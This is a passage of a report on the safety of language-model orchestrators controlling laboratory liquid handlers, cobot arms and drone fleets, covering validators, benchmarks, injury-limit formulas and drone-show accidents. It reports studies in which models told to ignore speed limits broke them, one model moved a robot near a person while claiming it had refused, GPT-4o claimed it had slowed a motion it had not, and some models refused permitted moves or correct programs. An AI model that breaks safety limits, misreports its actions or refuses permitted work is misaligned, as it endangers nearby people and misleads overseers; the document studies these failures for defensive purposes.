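The third command then fails because 300 + 150 exceeds 360. In practice the limit should be somewhat lower, to leave room for mixing and moving the plate. Delley and colleagues describe a digital twin that works this way. Before a program runs, it must meet a set of conditions in simulation, including container capacities.

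The total also has to start from the volume already in the well. If a technician had added 100 microlitres without recording it, the check would still allow two additions, and the well would end up holding 400. A liquid-level sensor or a camera could detect the unrecorded liquid before the run, but the log and the validator could not.

### Two permitted liquids in one waste bottle

A validator that checks each command separately can miss a dangerous chemical reaction. Many RNA extraction kits contain guanidine thiocyanate, and many laboratories disinfect with bleach. Both liquids may be on the orchestrator's approved list, with the waste bottle as an approved destination for each. A validator that checks the liquid, volume and destination of each command would pass them all, but the two liquids would react in the bottle and release toxic gas. This example is hypothetical, but the hazard is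 well known.

The waste bottle is harder to track than a well because it collects liquid from many runs and users. Guanidine may go in on Monday and bleach on Thursday, sent by an orchestrator with no record of Monday's run. The validator has to compare each new liquid with everything already in the bottle. With 20 approved liquids there are 190 pairs, a manageable table, but somebody has to fill it in and allow for concentration and physical form.

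Delley and colleagues include chemical compatibility tables in their checks, so the simulation rejects combinations that could react dangerously. Many systems have no such check. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* states that its safeguards control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. It suggests adding a chemical hazard assessment before people approve a campaign's limits.

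A gas detector or a thermometer in the waste bottle would detect the reaction only after it had started. Separate bottles for incompatible liquids are simpler and more reliable, as long as the plumbing, rather than the orchestrator, determines which bottle each liquid enters.

### Why low-cost liquid handlers fail silently

Most pipettes in these machines use a plunger to pull air and then liquid into the tip. The controller records that the plunger moved, but without another sensor it cannot detect whether any liquid entered the tip. It will therefore log a successful transfer even if the tip is missing, blocked or above the surface of the liquid.

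Hamilton's and Tecan's liquid handlers, which cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, have sensors that monitor the liquid. According to Setty and colleagues, Hamilton's machines record the pressure in every pipetting channel and compare it with the pattern expected for that type of liquid. Tecan's detect the liquid's surface by electrical capacitance and pressure. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, reports only software errors. It has no sensor for the liquid's surface and does not monitor whether liquid enters or leaves the tip.

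A crooked tip can make a liquid handler miss the well. *Principles of computer-controlled linear motion applied to an open-source affordable liquid handler* describes a home-built robot called OTTO, where fewer than 1% of the tips were malformed. If the rate were 0.5%, about 38% of plates that needed 96 tips would get at least one bad one. The designers added two optical sensors to measure how far each tip was out of line.

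Expensive liquid handlers can also deliver the wrong volumes. Google's faulty dilutions came from a Hamilton machine. *NGS implementation for monitoring SARS-CoV-2 variants in Chicagoland* describes a PerkinElmer machine that delivered inconsistent volumes because of pressure and tip-fit problems and needed several corrections after installation.

*PRISM* (2026) tests protocols written by language models on a simulated copy of the laboratory before they run. Setty and colleagues point out that the simulation covers the movement of the robots and plates but not the liquid inside the tip.

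### AEGIS: checking the program and watching the tip

Setty and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built AEGIS to reduce silent failures on the OT-2. One part checks a program before it runs, and the other monitors the pipette during the run.

The program check gives a language model the robot's code, a guide to its commands and 22 written rules, such as "use a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control". The team tested it on 24 programs. They had put one mistake into each of 13, and the other 11, which were supposed to be correct, came from Opentrons tutorials and its program library. Two of those 11 turned out to reuse a tip by mistake, so 15 programs were faulty and 9 were correct.

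All five language models caught every fault. The best three, including a free open-weight model, each raised one false alarm, for an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were justified, and a perfect score is 1. Conventional pattern-matching with the rules alone missed five faults and scored 0.74. Without the rules, the language models still caught every fault but raised more false alarms. GPT-4o rejected eight of the nine correct programs. People would soon ignore a check with that many false alarms, making it useless.

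These results support combining rules with a model, but the test was easy in one respect, because each planted mistake broke a rule that the model had been given. All fifteen mistakes were caught, but a sample that small is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with missing up to 18% of such faults. The rules cover contamination, step order, missing steps, and sources and destinations. Setty and colleagues do not list well capacity or chemical compatibility among them, so a program could pass and still overflow a well or mix incompatible liquids in the waste.

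In the second part, an ordinary webcam takes four pictures of the tip during each transfer, and a simple statistical model compares them with pictures of normal transfers. If a transfer looks unusual, Claude Opus 4.7 assesses the pictures from three points of view, and AEGIS pauses the robot if any assessment finds a failure.

On recorded transfers from a large pipette, the statistical model caught 23 of 36 planted failures (64%). It also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers, so the team does not let it stop the robot by itself. It caught only one of six air bubbles, the same kind of fault that Claude had trouble with at Genentech. On a smaller pipette, the F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.47 because the tip filled too few pixels.

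The team then tested the whole monitor on a working OT-2, with five runs for each condition and one planted failure in each run.

| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught when Claude saw only unusual transfers | Caught when Claude saw every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
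| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

Water is the most serious limitation, since many laboratory liquids are just as colourless. Setty and colleagues explain that a transparent liquid in a transparent tip has almost no contrast from the side. A better camera would help only partly, so they propose measuring what arrived by viewing the plate from above after the run. But the limit may not be entirely optical. On the recorded transfers, the statistical model caught 8 of 12 failures with water, the same as with red dye, so the pictures did contain some of the information. The later steps of the live system failed to use it.

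The monitor is also slow. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed transfer, because AEGIS had to collect the pictures, wait for Claude's response and then let the robot finish its current sequence. If a program uses the same tip for several wells, the next well may be contaminated by then. So AEGIS can save the rest of a plate, but it can't prevent a splash or a collision.

### What language models know about laboratory hazards

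A validator can only enforce limits that somebody has thought of, so it matters whether the orchestrator recognises a hazard while planning. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory situations. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025 or earlier.

GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a situation themselves, none scored above 70%. They did best on common hazards, averaging 70%, and worst on ways someone might carry out the procedure improperly, averaging 53%. An orchestrator especially needs to recognize these mistakes, because it chooses the procedure.

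The small model GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards, with 68%, partly because it wrote longer lists. GPT-4o overtook it when every model had to name the same number of hazards. Zhou and colleagues also found that models often concentrated on one dramatic danger and neglected others. Giving the models reference documents often made their answers worse.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) added pictures and planning. The researchers used a robot's cameras to photograph 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, identified the hazards and wrote a safe plan, which sometimes meant stopping or refusing. The 33 models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent when the benchmark appeared in March.

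| | Multiple-choice questions | Combined safety score | High-risk tasks rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |

The safety score averages several measures, some of which penalise a model for naming extra hazards, so 53.7% does not mean that GPT-5.2 would act safely about half the time. But people lost fewer than 5 points between the two tests, while GPT-5.2 lost almost 23, which suggests a real gap between recognising a correct answer and planning safely. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice test, but their safety scores were 41.7% and 51.2%. A laboratory should therefore not choose an orchestrator by its score on a multiple-choice safety test.

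Sun and colleagues also found that models gave little attention to glassware and other transparent objects. This weakness would add to the contrast problem in AEGIS. Safety performance fell substantially when the team removed the explicit safety rules from the models' instructions. Laboratories can easily supply such rules, but the models still made serious mistakes when they had them.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a related test of newer models, with 756 questions based on real laboratory records in organic chemistry and materials science. For each question, the model is given evidence such as a photograph or an instrument reading and must say what is happening or what to do next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of eight models with 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.6%. The questions cover laboratory judgement in general, and safety is only one part of that.

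People also scored low on a subset of 100 questions. Five researchers at PhD level averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. The strongest models were close to the researchers, although five people are a small sample. The three best models' most common errors were misreading the evidence and choosing an explanation or action that did not fit it. An orchestrator may have only the picture and, unlike a researcher at the bench, no way to tilt the flask and look again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

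### Accidents so far

As of early December 2026, no published report appears to describe an injury, a fire or serious equipment damage caused by a language model's command in a laboratory. Human-written scripts caused the documented breakages at the Hein Lab. The known faults in work directed by language models, such as the bubbles at Genentech and the badly placed tips at Google, wasted time and spoiled some measurements.

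This is weak evidence of safety, because few laboratories let language models control equipment and many of the published trials used dyes, water or other low-hazard materials. Data on ordinary laboratory accidents are poor too. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* argues that academic chemistry lacks the data to understand its own hazards. Laboratories may never count a wrong result as an accident, and one that discards a plate with strange results may not ask whether the plan, the pipette or the sample was at fault.

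*Molecular LLM Agents* recommends recording errors, human interventions, blocked actions, exceeded budgets and recoveries. For a liquid handler, that record should also include the number of transfers and the sensors in use. Three recorded faults in 10,000 transfers would be reassuring on a machine that measures every volume, but on an OT-2 without a camera, most faults could have gone unrecorded.

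## What can go wrong in a cobot cell?

In a cobot cell, people work within reach of the arm, whereas they usually stand outside a liquid handler's enclosure. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry said they used cobots. Most cobots still work beside people on separate tasks. Cobots' low force and rounded edges make many contacts harmless, but whether a contact is harmless also depends on what the arm is holding, how fast it moves and what is behind the person.

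### How an arm injures people

A moving arm can strike someone. It can do more harm by pressing a hand against a table, because the hand can't move away. The tool or the part in the gripper may be sharp or hot. A gripper that opens early or loses its vacuum drops its load. A stopped arm can start again while someone is reaching into the cell.

All of these hazards exist with conventional programs. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that robots able to lift only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous ways. It also says that a robot moves predictably as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, and that a change to either can alter the motion. An orchestrator may choose a different part, tool, speed or path from one cycle to the next.

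According to EU-OSHA, when a safety function fails and the robot stops, it should resume only after an operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space. An agent that treats the stop as an ordinary error may send its last command again, much as Claude kept pipetting into the foaming well at Genentech. The orchestrator should have no tool call that can clear such a stop.

### Limiting the force of a contact

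Power and force limiting, the first of the two main protections, allows the arm to touch people but limits how hard. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for cobots that is now part of the main robot safety standard, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

The force and pressure limits come from research at the University of Mainz, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The researchers measured the force and pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 parts of the body. The limits are therefore stricter than they would be if they were based on the onset of injury. For contacts shorter than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice as high as for longer contacts.

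An installer has to convert a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring is the soft tissue, with stiffness k. The tissue is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then it has absorbed the energy

E = ½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v²

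where v is the arm's speed before contact. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. If F_max is the highest permitted force, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Suppose an arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts. The specification counts half of that plus the load, so m_R is 10 kilograms with an empty gripper and 15 with a 5-kilogram part. It gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms. If a fixed surface traps the forearm, the forearm can't recoil, and Zanella and colleagues treat m_H as infinite. The formula then gives these permitted speeds:

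| Situation | Permitted speed compared with the first row |
|---|---|
| Empty gripper, forearm free to move | 100% |
| 5-kilogram load, forearm free to move | 97% |
| Empty gripper, forearm trapped | 41% |
| 5-kilogram load, forearm trapped | 33% |
| Empty gripper, forearm free, contact area a tenth as large | 10% |

The robot's load makes little difference when the person's forearm is free, because the forearm is light and the robot arm pushes it aside. Trapping the forearm or hitting it with a sharp edge matters much more. The last row follows from the pressure limit, since the permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by the contact area. An orchestrator can therefore make a previously safe speed unsafe by picking up a metal bracket by the wrong end or taking a shortcut close to a wall.

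The arm's force limit may not protect a worker from the edge of a bracket it is holding. A force of 100 newtons produces ten times the pressure on a tenth of the area, but the arm measures 100 newtons either way. Somebody has to program the controller to account for the edge or keep such parts out of the cell.

In this model, doubling the speed doubles the peak force. The effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow, so a new path can change the force even at the same speed. Zanella and colleagues note that estimating the effective mass as half the moving mass is often too cautious but can be too lenient in some poses.

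### Keeping the arm at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring, the other main protection, stops the arm before a person can reach it. A scanner or camera measures the distance between them, and the safety system stops the arm if the distance falls below

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. If the system can't measure it, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre, according to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*.
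- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person crosses the boundary until the arm begins to brake.
- T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop.
- v_r is the arm's speed towards the person.
- B is the distance the arm covers while braking.
- C is an allowance for how far a hand or another body part may intrude before the sensor detects it.
- Z is the combined uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

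If the arm brakes at a constant rate, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed, so B = v_r T_s / 2. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a similar simplification. The examples below assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. They leave out C and Z, which the calculation for a real cell must include.

| | Arm at 0.5 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Arm at 0.5 m/s, stops in 0.6 s | Arm at 1.5 m/s, stops in 0.6 s |
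|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the person walks | 0.64 m | 1.12 m | 1.12 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.08 m | 0.15 m | 0.45 m |
| S | 0.77 m | 1.32 m | 1.72 m |

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance, so stopping time matters even when the arm is slow. Faster arms take longer to stop, especially large ones, as *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out.

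Now suppose an installer sets the protected zone at 0.77 metres for the slow arm, and an orchestrator later raises the speed to 1.5 metres per second. When someone walks across the boundary, the gap shrinks by 0.31 metres during the 0.1-second reaction time, leaving 0.46 metres. The arm then starts to brake, but they collide about 0.16 seconds later, while the arm is still moving at 1.1 metres per second. The scanner and brakes worked as designed, but the zone was too small for the new speed.

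The safety configuration can prevent this by capping the speed at 0.5 metres per second, whatever the orchestrator requests, or the safety system can recalculate S continuously from the arm's actual speed. A speed cap alone isn't enough for the case in the middle column, where the arm moves no faster but takes twice as long to stop, perhaps because it carries a heavier part. The zone then needs to be 1.32 metres. The installer has to limit the load as well, or size the zone for the worst permitted combination of load and speed.

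Companies also have a reason to want faster arms. Bricher and Müller adjusted a KUKA arm's speed to the position of the nearest human body part, which shortened the work cycle by up to 15%. Their system was a research prototype without safety certification. An orchestrator told to shorten the cycle could speed up the arm without tracking where people are, which would reduce the safety margin.

### Programs that models write for arms

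Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology tested 21 programs that a language model wrote for ABB's industrial arms in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*. The model used manuals and working examples, and the team ran some of the programs in ABB's simulator. All 21 programs had a valid structure, but a closer review of ten flagged four for faults including missing tools, unsafe motion patterns and excessive speed.

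One case shows how a new workpiece can make a working program fail. The program released 100-millimetre-tall boxes with the tool's reference point 40 millimetres above the top. When the team used the same release height for a 200-millimetre-tall box, the reference point was 60 millimetres inside the box and the suction cup didn't release it. On a real line, the arm might have carried the box away on its next move. The simulator exposed the fault because the workflow checked whether the box had stayed on the pallet. The simulated cell had no people in it, so the study can't show how often such programs would break rules about working near people.

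*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with hazards to people. GPT-4o wrote programs for a UR3e, a small cobot. Conventional software then checked the resulting motion for five problems: collisions, high speed, excessive use of space, fast movement with the gripper's fingers pointing forward, and gaps that could trap a hand.

The team first compared this software with putting the rules in GPT-4o's instructions. On three simulated tasks, programs written with the separate checks scored an average of 7.7 out of 10, against 6.3 with the rules alone. With the rules alone, GPT-4o often treated programs with collisions or high speeds as safe. It sometimes wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion was still unsafe. Neither method reliably removed the places where a hand could get caught, which is a serious gap because the safe speed is much lower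 where a hand can be trapped.

Eighteen people then used the system. Those with the checks scored higher on the first two tasks (6.8 against 5.6, and 6.7 against 5.4), but the difference on the hardest task could have been due to chance. The same five checks produced the scores, so the study shows that they helped people fix the problems they detect, but it provides much less evidence about other hazards. One participant paid little attention to speed because they assumed the robot would be behind a barrier.

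Two smaller studies give mixed evidence. In *Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM‑Supported Industrial Workflows* (Trapero, Robin and colleagues, 2026), operators changed a cobot's path by conversing with a language model in a simulated assembly task. The model produced working code within one or two prompts, and operators made fewer errors and showed less strain. *Alpha* (2026) introduced faults into simulated arm tasks, including targets that the arm couldn't reach. A scripted controller reached outside the workspace only at the highest fault level, while a model-driven controller also did so at low and medium levels. No level produced more than two incidents, which is too few to establish a difference in risk.

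### Speed limits under live control

The most detailed count of broken safety rules comes from a test on a humanoid robot's controls, but the rules would also suit a cobot. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) told four language models to keep the robot below 30% of its maximum speed when a person was within 1 metre, and to stop it when the person was within half a metre. Other rules covered the camera, the battery and the edge of the workspace. The sensor readings were text, and no robot moved. Each model received a scripted series of 100 commands, some of which told it to ignore the speed limit. It received the series five times with the full conversation and five times with a shortened history.

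| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full history | Violations in 500 commands, shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| qwen3:8b | 156 | 51 |

In one case, with a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at 50% speed but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the command. Anyone who read only the reply would have believed that the robot was standing still. The models also refused slow movements that the rules permitted. When the team repeated the test in a physics simulation, Claude and Gemini broke no rules, but the other two models continued to break them.

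These are small or older models, and today's strongest models may do better. Changing how much of the conversation GPT-4o-mini could see nearly doubled its violations, so a change that looks unrelated to safety can affect how well a model follows a speed limit. Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving hard limits to conventional monitors.

Response times support the same recommendation. The fastest model had a median response time of 1.26 seconds. If T_r in the separation formula were that long, the slow arm from the first column would need a protected zone of 3.2 metres instead of 0.77.

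Some designs give the model a larger role. In *Safety-Aware LLM Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, software retrieves passages from safety standards, and the model Qwen3-8B uses them to set a speed and force limit for each action. The project reports success in four scenarios but not the number of trials. In Bajrami and colleagues' test, a model of the same family and size broke the most rules, even though its instructions included the exact limits. A model could reasonably suggest a lower limit than the installer's, but it shouldn't be able to raise that limit.

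### Checking a movement before it happens

A motion planner is conventional software that computes a path for the arm and can reject any path that would hit something. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) put one between Claude Sonnet 4 and a real UFactory 850 arm at Imperial College London. Claude could name an object and an action, but it couldn't specify positions or paths. The planner built a three-dimensional model of the scene from camera images, tested the whole movement against it, and sent the arm only paths that were reachable and free of collisions.

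The team ran four pouring tasks ten times each. The system succeeded in 80% of trials on the simplest task and 60% on the hardest. A hand-written script succeeded in 90% and 10% of trials on the same two tasks. These figures measure completed tasks, so a failure may mean only that the planner refused to move the arm. Without retries, average success fell from 72.5% to 25%. A retry is usually harmless at this stage because a rejected plan has not moved anything.

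In ten further trials, the arm moved fruit into a bowl. It succeeded nine times and collided once, because the system had misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view and planned a path that wasn't actually clear. The planner also checked the scene before the movement and received no feedback during it, so it couldn't respond to a hand that entered after the check. A cell with people in it would still need separation monitoring or force limiting.

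In other systems the model writes some of the rules that the planner enforces. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) audited 100 motion constraints that a model had written for a real arm's tasks. Six were wrong, all because they were too strict, so the planner found no permitted path and the arm stayed still. A constraint that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose. The audit found no dangerous errors, but with a sample of 100, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

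A robot can follow a collision-free path and still hand someone a knife blade-first, so other researchers check the plan before any software computes a path. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) compares a factory plan with formal safety rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives that rule and the sequence of steps that would break it, then writes a new plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which screens for unsafe commands before execution. Its evaluation covered 230 written tasks, 30 simulated scenarios and experiments on a real robot. If a sharp edge is missing from both the rules and the description of the scene, an unsafe plan could still pass the plan check and the motion planner.

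### Injury records

OSHA's *Robotics* page lists a 1984 report from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health on an accident with a conventional industrial robot. A worker entered the robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned between the back of the robot and a steel safety pole. Because the pole was fixed, the worker was crushed rather than just pushed. A robot running a correct program can cause an accident like this if someone is in the wrong place, and people are more likely to be there if they can't predict when the arm will move.

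No injury in a cobot cell appears to have been publicly traced to a command written by a language model. As with laboratories, this is little reassurance, because the studies above mostly used simulators or small research arms, and few put people within reach of a moving robot. An accident report also might not mention a model's role. If an orchestrator raised the speed an hour before a collision, the report could give the cause as "excessive speed" unless the cell recorded which command changed the setting and what sent it.

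## What can go wrong with a fleet of drones?

A drone that loses power in flight falls, whereas brakes in a cobot's joints usually hold its arm still when the power is cut. An emergency stop that cuts the motors can therefore injure someone under a drone, even though the same kind of stop can prevent an injury in a cobot cell. Drones in a fleet can also hit one another, and one wrong command can reach all of them within seconds.

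### Why a drone can't just stop

A drone needs a fallback, an action its autopilot takes when the radio link, position signal or battery fails. The right fallback depends on where the drone is.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A good position signal and enough battery | In the path of a helicopter, or with the battery nearly empty |
| Return to the launch point | The correct launch point, a clear route and enough battery for the wind | Behind a tall building, or after a launch from a boat that has since moved |
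| Land on the spot | Clear ground below | Over a crowd, a road or water |
| Cut the motors | Nobody below or ahead | Over or near people |

A drone keeps moving forward after its motors are cut. A fall from 40 metres takes almost 3 seconds, so a drone flying at 10 metres per second can land nearly 30 metres farther on.

In May 2026, a show of up to 1,000 drones over Sydney Harbour used three of these fallbacks in one evening. The operator, SkyMagic, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency for making the drones' positions unreliable. Eighty-nine drones landed automatically, most apparently in the water. The pilots ordered the others to hover, assessed the problem and then sent them home. There were no reports of injuries. SkyMagic said no drone had crossed the safety boundary, although a worker nearby heard some hit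 the wharf. The automatic landings would have been far more dangerous over a crowd.

The return fallback can fail for the same reason it was needed. At a show in SeaTac, near Seattle, in July 2024, several drones lost satellite positioning and began to land. According to The Washington Times (2024), the pilot tried to bring the fleet back, but more drones lost the signal and dropped into a lake. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* reports that the operator's safety plan named the lake as the place to end a flight in an emergency. If an orchestrator moved the same show to a car park without changing the fallback, the drones would come down on the cars and anyone among them.

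The battery reserve a drone needs also depends on the place. At 10 metres per second, a drone 3 kilometres from its launch point needs 5 minutes to return in still air, but 10 minutes against a wind of 5 metres per second. A reserve of 6 minutes is enough only on a calm day, and hovering while an orchestrator decides what to do uses up the same reserve. A fleet needs a larger reserve because the aircraft can't all land at once. If 20 drones share a landing pad and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits more than 6 minutes. Many autopilots also make a drone climb to a preset height before it flies home. If every aircraft has the same setting, a command to return sends the whole fleet to the same point at the same height.

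### Old positions and unclear places

If a model takes 5 seconds to plan from the drones' positions, two drones flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each will be 100 metres closer together by the time it answers.

When a drone loses its link, the orchestrator's information about it becomes even more out of date. The drone may be flying home while the orchestrator's last record places it over the search area, so the orchestrator might send another drone across its route. When the link returns, a delayed command could arrive and send the first drone back to work on a nearly empty battery. Commands should therefore expire after a few seconds, and the autopilot should reject any command that would cancel a low-battery return.

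A person who says "search the field by the school" usually knows which school they mean, but the model has to turn the phrase into coordinates, and the map may show three schools. The autopilot will accept any of the three that lies inside the geofence. Similarly, "home" could mean the launch point, the depot or the place where the operator is standing. Heights can be ambiguous too. If the ground is 32 metres above sea level, a drone sent to "40 metres" flies 40 metres above the ground when the software measures from the ground, but only 8 metres above it when the software measures from sea level. Operators can catch many of these mistakes if they see the chosen point and height on a map before take-off.

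### One mistake in every aircraft

Suppose each drone in a fleet of 500 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a show, and the failures are independent. There is a 39% chance that at least one drone fails, but almost no chance that 40 fail together. A wrong instruction can make many drones fail at once, because every drone receives it and the failures are no longer independent.

If all 500 drones shift 20 metres to the left, they stay the same distance apart but endanger the people on that side. If only some shift, they cross the paths of the others and collide.

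Automation can also make a problem worse by continuing a flight after something has gone wrong. ATSB (2025), Australia's transport safety investigator, describes a show with 500 drones in Docklands, Melbourne, in July 2023. Soon after launch, the pilot noticed that many of the drones were out of position. The drones still set off automatically for the show area, and on the way some collided and others crossed the geofence. A rule that every drone must be in position before the next stage begins could have kept them near the launch site.

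### The Orlando accident

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements was about to fly a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Its crew had laid out 500 drones on a small peninsula, each about 27 centimetres across and weighing almost a kilogram. No language model was involved in what followed.

According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), about five drones were not accepting their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show, and rebooted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed a fault, so the crew removed them. The rest showed green, and the countdown began.

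But the crew had not sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly at about half past six. As they lit up and moved towards the first picture, some changed position and height, collided and fell.

The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) lists the errors that the investigators found in the show's settings:

| Setting | Error | Effect |
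|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | About 5 metres from the intended place | The software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths |
| Heading | Rotated by about 7 degrees | The show moved about 18 metres closer to the spectators |
| Update after the crew adjusted the centre | Reached 498 of the 500 drones | Two drones had different positions from the rest |
| Geofence buffer | 5 metres instead of 1 | The safety area shrank |

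The effect of a seven-degree rotation grows with distance from the centre. It moves a point 100 metres away by about 12 metres, and a point 150 metres away by about 18 metres.

Sky Elements had cut its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 only 12 days before the show, and the pilot hadn't updated the laptop. The buffer was apparently the distance a drone could stray beyond the show area before reaching the fence, so the old setting put the fence 4 metres closer to the crowd. The setting is easy to misread because a larger buffer sounds safer.

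One of the drones in a show at Lake Eola in Orlando hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone flew for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and came down after its software registered an impact. It reached 106 kilometres per hour before it crossed the geofence and was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour when it struck the boy. At that speed it had roughly the energy of a one-kilogram weight dropped from 20 metres.

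The geofence was in the wrong place, and neither account of the final report describes a malfunction in it. A drone moving at 106 kilometres per hour covers 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds, and it keeps going even if the autopilot cuts the motors at the fence. The distance between the fence and the crowd protects people, and the wrong settings had removed much of it.

FOX 35 Orlando puts the number of drones out of control at 43, although the drones recovered and those lost in the lake add up to 48. The pilot let the show continue, judging that it would be more dangerous to pause it and recover hundreds of drones in mid-air, and the remaining aircraft finished and landed without further trouble. The crew in Sydney made the opposite choice, and that also ended without reported injuries. Which choice is safer depends on the software and on what the crew has rehearsed, so an orchestrator shouldn't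 have to work it out during the emergency.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the actual launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows in three years, told investigators that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have prevented the accident. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a pilot's licence over safety violations at the show. Sky Elements says it now has two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

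An orchestrator could enter the wrong heading, keep an old setting, or treat an update as complete when it had reached only 498 of 500 drones. A validator that compares the flight paths with the geofence would find nothing wrong if both used the same incorrect centre and heading. To catch that error, it needs a measurement that doesn't come from the plan. Each drone's satellite receiver already reports its position before take-off. Software could compare those 500 positions with the planned launch grid and keep the motors off if they don't match, but somebody would still have to measure where the crowd is.

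### Plans that a model finishes on the ground

In the most cautious designs, the language model does its work before take-off. *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to choreograph small drones to music. The model receives the times of a song's beats and chooses where the drones should be on each beat. A safety filter, which is conventional optimisation software, then changes the paths as little as possible to keep the drones apart, inside the flying area and within the power of their motors.

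The team tested two ways for the model to write a dance. They counted a plan as usable if it had valid syntax and never put two drones in the same place at the same time, which is a low standard. When the model had to write coordinates for every drone, about half of its plans were usable with 10 drones, fewer than a fifth with 50, and none with the largest swarms. When it chose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, about 85% were usable with small swarms and about 65% with 200 drones. Sending each error back to the model, at most twice, raised these rates to between 85% and 100%. Each rate comes from only 15 plans.

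The swarms of up to 200 drones flew only in simulation, where the filter prevented collisions that the model's own paths would have caused. In real flights, a motion-capture system tracked up to 20 palm-sized Crazyflie drones, which stayed within about 5 centimetres of their planned paths on average. The filter is fast enough to run during a flight of that size, but the team computed the paths beforehand to avoid delays and ensure that the filter found a solution. It may not find one when a larger swarm has an infeasible plan.

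GPT-4 took about 7.5 seconds to respond, a delay that doesn't matter while the drones are on the ground. But safe paths don't protect people if the drones never receive them, as happened in Orlando, or if the flying area is in the wrong place.

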